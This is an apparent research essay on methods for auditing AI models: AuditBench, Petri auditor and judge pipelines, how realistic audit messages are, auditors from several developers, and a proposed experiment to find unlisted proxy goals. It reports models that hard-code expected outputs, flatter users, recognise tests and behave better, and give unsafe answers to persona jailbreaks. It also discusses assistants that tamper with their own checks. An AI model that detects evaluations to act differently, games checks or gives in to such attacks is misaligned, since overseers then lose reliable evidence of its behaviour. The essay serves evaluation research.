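AuditBench also offers a little evidence on what happens when two testing methods have different blind spots. One of its tools was an early version of Petri, the open-ended auditing program mentioned earlier. Petri starts from *seed instructions*, short descriptions of something to try. According to Anthropic, an auditor model then sends messages to the target, simulates any tools the target uses, and can go back and try a different approach. A judge model scores the transcript. In AuditBench, the investigator could read the 50 most notable of 106 Petri transcripts before or while chatting with the target directly.

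Overall, this lowered the success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%. But in 41 of 64 runs, investigators with Petri's results recognised a model that defers to users even when they are wrong, compared with 17 runs for chat alone. In 37 of 64 runs, they recognised a model that withholds information from people who might harm animals, compared with 60 for chat alone.

If runs were independent, one run of each kind would find the deferential model about 74% of the time and the animal-welfare model about 97% of the time, compared with about 46% and almost 100% for two chat runs. The researchers chose these two behaviours because they contrast sharply, so the benefit of mixing would be smaller on a typical pair. The benefit also depends on keeping the two investigations separate. Investigators who read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as those with chat alone, and in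 half of these runs they used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. An evaluator with two sources should let each one finish before either sees the other's results.

Sometimes the investigators had the evidence but missed its meaning. More varied tests wouldn't have helped with one model that hard-codes expected outputs. A tool that reads a model's internal activity had pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hard-coding.

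The best evidence on persona conditioning comes from attacks on a single target model, in which Deng and colleagues tested their generated personas with and without the existing rewriting method. Expert personas alone drew unsafe responses to 16% of requests, about 45% more than the existing method, while ordinary-user personas alone drew fewer than that method. The existing method's successful requests were mostly about historical scenarios, and adding expert personas widened the range of strategies. This suggests that using personas can uncover new ways to produce a known kind of failure. The experiment looked only for unsafe responses, so it provides little evidence about unexpected kinds of failure.

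### More realistic messages in the same scenarios

Another team in Anthropic's Fellows programme used base models in full audits in 2026. They hoped to make the audits more realistic, because a target that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user.

The generators took a short description of a message and wrote the message. One was the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, prompted with many pairs of descriptions and real messages from WildChat. Two others were base models trained further on such pairs, Llama 3.1 70B on 200,000 and DeepSeek V3.1 on 20,000. Messages from all three were much harder to distinguish from 100 real ones than messages from Claude Haiku 4.5, even when Haiku was also given many examples.

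The generators did worse on coding. The researchers took 45 messages that one of them had sent to a coding agent, had a model describe each message, and asked the generators to recreate the messages from the descriptions. The trained DeepSeek model did best, and the prompted Llama model did poorly. The differences are uncertain with so few messages, but evaluators of coding assistants shouldn't assume that a base model that imitates ordinary chatbot users well can also imitate programmers.

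They then gave Petri's auditor access to the prompted Llama model. The auditor described a message, received several versions from Llama and chose one to send. A judge saw an audit next to a real conversation and had to pick out the audit, so a perfect imitation would give it an error rate of 50%. When the judge saw only the opening message, access to Llama raised its error rate from 23% to 47%. When the judge saw the whole audit, access to Llama did not raise the error rate.

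To find out why, the researchers sorted the judge's reasons. The tool had made the user's behaviour seem more natural, but the judge still recognised audits by their harmful subject matter and the way the conversations escalated. Harmful subject matter is an imperfect clue, since the judge also treated real conversations about harmful situations as suspicious. The team concluded that the tool wasn't worth adding to Petri in its current form, and that better scenarios and more natural storylines would probably help more. The trial had only 50 audits per method, all about sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily).

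None of this measures coverage, because the auditor, a chat model, still decided what each message should be about, and the base model only supplied the wording. To test what a base model adds to coverage, the researchers would have had to let it choose the situations, then count the problems the audits found.

Making an audit more realistic can reduce the number of failures it finds. When Anthropic revised Petri's seed instructions and added a filter for implausible messages, Claude models recognised the tests much less often, but several targets also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that this was probably because opportunities for bad behaviour now came later, surrounded by mundane material, and some targets missed them.

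Realism remains a serious problem for audits. In its May 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found that the model could easily tell fully simulated sessions from real ones, and attributed this to subtle clues in the style and narrative of text written by language models. The model had more trouble recognising sessions that began with long stretches of real internal work.

### Auditors from two developers

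Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, is the clearest example of auditing with several developers' models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each investigated every target using the same 181 seed instructions, producing 362 transcripts per target. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then each scored every transcript, for a total of 1,086 scores per target.

Later comparisons also used models from several developers. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as auditors. For Opus 4.8, the nonprofit Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute ran Petri 3.0 with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored the transcripts each time.

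All three sets of published results are averages, without separate scores for each auditor or a count of the problems that only one auditor found. An evaluator would need this information before paying for a second developer's model.

The average score doesn't show how many different problems an audit found. Suppose two auditors each draw four serious failures from a target, with each failure in a separate conversation. The audit has found four problems if the auditors found the same ones and eight if they found different ones, but the average score is the same. A rare problem also barely changes the average. On Petri 2.0's scale from 0 to 1, one transcript with the maximum score from all three judges raises the average over 362 transcripts by less than 0.003.

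Averages suit Petri's purpose of comparing models. If one auditor tends to provoke a certain kind of target more than the other does, using both makes the ranking fairer, even if the two auditors find exactly the same problems.

Anthropic's larger internal audits draw on a narrower range of investigators. In the audit of Mythos Preview, the investigators were Mythos Preview itself and a version of Claude Opus 4.6 without safety training. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, both investigators were versions of Claude Mythos 5, which was also the judge. They carried out about 4,100 investigations of each target, based on about 2,100 scenarios, mostly written by people. Neither this document nor Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has a section that uses Petri to compare models.

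The September document lists seven possible blind spots of the audit, including very long tasks, work with other AI agents and languages other than English, but not the investigators' shared origin. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about the May report, arguing that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise well, and regards this as an inherent limit of behavioural tests. That limit applies to rare behaviours in general, but tests from another source could often reveal a failure that the first source's tests rarely find.

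The handwritten scenarios, called seeds, may matter more than the choice of auditor. In its advice on writing seeds for Petri, Anthropic says that most of the time goes into brainstorming, with ideas from real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. Both auditors then work from the same seeds, so neither is likely to test an assistant that can edit its own checks unless a seed involves one.

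Separate audits sometimes disagree. Anthropic's internal audit found that Opus 4.8 remarked more often on being tested than other recent Claude models did, while Petri's results indicated the opposite, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Opus 4.8*. The two audits used different scenarios, tools and investigators, so the disagreement can't be attributed to GPT-5.5's role in Petri.

Researchers outside the companies often use the same model as auditor and judge. In their *Petri* audits, *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used GPT-5.5 for both roles, and *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Others vary only the judge. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against published rules of behaviour. It used judges from three developers, but GPT-4.1 wrote all 2,360 test prompts.

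GPT-4.1 also answered the draft prompts and scored its own answers, and those scores guided the choice of final prompts. The tests may therefore fit GPT-4.1's weaknesses better than those of the other 15 models. Adding more judges can't correct for that or for a flaw in the rules. One rule asked for generic safety advice in emergencies, and the judges marked several models down for explaining how to perform CPR.

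### Searching for the circumstances of a failure

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses generators that learn from real messages but don't just reproduce the usual mix of them. One model proposes categories of request, such as questions in Chinese about family roles. Another writes realistic requests that fit the category. The target model answers them, and a third model scores how badly each answer breaks a stated principle, such as not being sexist.

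The search then moves towards categories with high scores. In one version, training adjusts the model that proposes categories. In the other, a language model identifies what the highest-scoring requests so far have in common and describes a new category, which the system tests and refines. A filter lowers the scores of requests that openly ask for bad behaviour, so the search favours failures that would surprise an ordinary user.

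Rahn and colleagues tried this on seven models and 12 principles. With the same number of requests to the target, both versions found categories that scored worse than those found by random sampling from the natural mix. Some results were unexpected. For example, one model was much more likely to predict that AI would rule humanity if the user asked about future technology in Chinese and wanted a numbered list. A tester might think of each feature separately but would probably never try that combination.

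A generator modelled on real users can reach unusual situations if something steers it towards them. Here a scoring model did the steering, which works only if that model can recognise violations. An assistant that tries to pass the checks usually returns code that looks fine, so its answers would get low scores and the search would have no signal to guide it. Rahn and colleagues also measured success by the worst category found, so the results don't show how many different failures each method would find. They didn't include a chat model proposing the categories in the comparison, which would be the obvious alternative for most evaluators.

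### Proxy goals that nobody has listed

No published study appears to have measured whether base models, several developers' models or personas help an audit discover proxy goals that nobody had listed. AuditBench comes close, but its designers chose all 14 behaviours. Rahn and colleagues found circumstances that they hadn't anticipated, but in each one the target broke a principle already on their list.

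A suitable experiment would need targets whose goals nobody had chosen. Researchers could create these much as CoinRun did by accident, by training many small coding assistants with accurate rewards on sets of tasks that each contain several coincidences. In one set, for example, the correct solution might always be the shortest one that passes, leave existing files alone, and include a comment. Some assistants would learn to follow one of these patterns instead of the instructions, and even the people who trained them wouldn't know in advance which.

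Separate teams would then audit the assistants without seeing the training tasks. Each team would have the same budget and the same brief, to find any behaviour that a user wouldn't want, but a different source of tests:

- one chat model, given the same prompt each time
- that chat model, asked to list many situations before writing any tests
- that chat model, writing as a different person for each test
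- a base model, with another model correcting only the formatting
- chat models from three developers, sharing the budget

The second source needs almost no resources, so it serves as a baseline that the more elaborate sources should have to beat. The same investigator model and panel of judges would handle the tests from every source, so that only the test writer differed.

After the audits, the researchers would test each assistant on thousands of new tasks in which they broke the coincidences one at a time. They would also follow up every problem any team reported, because an assistant may have learned a pattern that its trainers never noticed. People who didn't know a report's source would decide whether it was right. The main result would be how many distinct, confirmed proxy goals each source found, and how many of those no other source found.

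The researchers could record separately whether a test reached the fault and whether anyone noticed. To check the first, they could train some reference assistants on tasks without the coincidences and send them the same requests. If the target's code differed from the reference assistants' code much more than theirs differed from one another's, the test had probably reached a fault, even if the judges saw nothing wrong. Otherwise, a source of revealing tests could look useless because the investigator failed to understand the results, as happened with the contest formats in AuditBench.

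The experiment would also need a large number of goals, however many tests each team ran. *Alignment Forecasting* ran 1,500 audits per method but covered only 15 kinds of failure. Scores within each kind were related, so the paper didn't treat the audits as independent and limited its conclusions accordingly. Suppose one source finds 40% of proxy goals and another finds 55%. If each source audited different assistants, the experiment would need about 170 goals per source for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving every source the same assistants should reduce that number, but AuditBench's 14 behaviours would still be far too few.

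Researchers could run smaller experiments with existing models, code and transcripts. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models and code, so researchers could replace the second model that writes the inputs with a base model, a group of models or a set of personas, while keeping the number of inputs fixed. This would measure only the discovery of planted behaviours, but it would separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The Petri 2.0 transcripts could partly show, without any new audits, whether auditors from different developers find different problems. Someone would have to label each confirmed problem and count how many were found by Claude alone, by GPT alone and by both. Running one of the auditors a second time on the same seeds would then show how many of the differences were due to chance.
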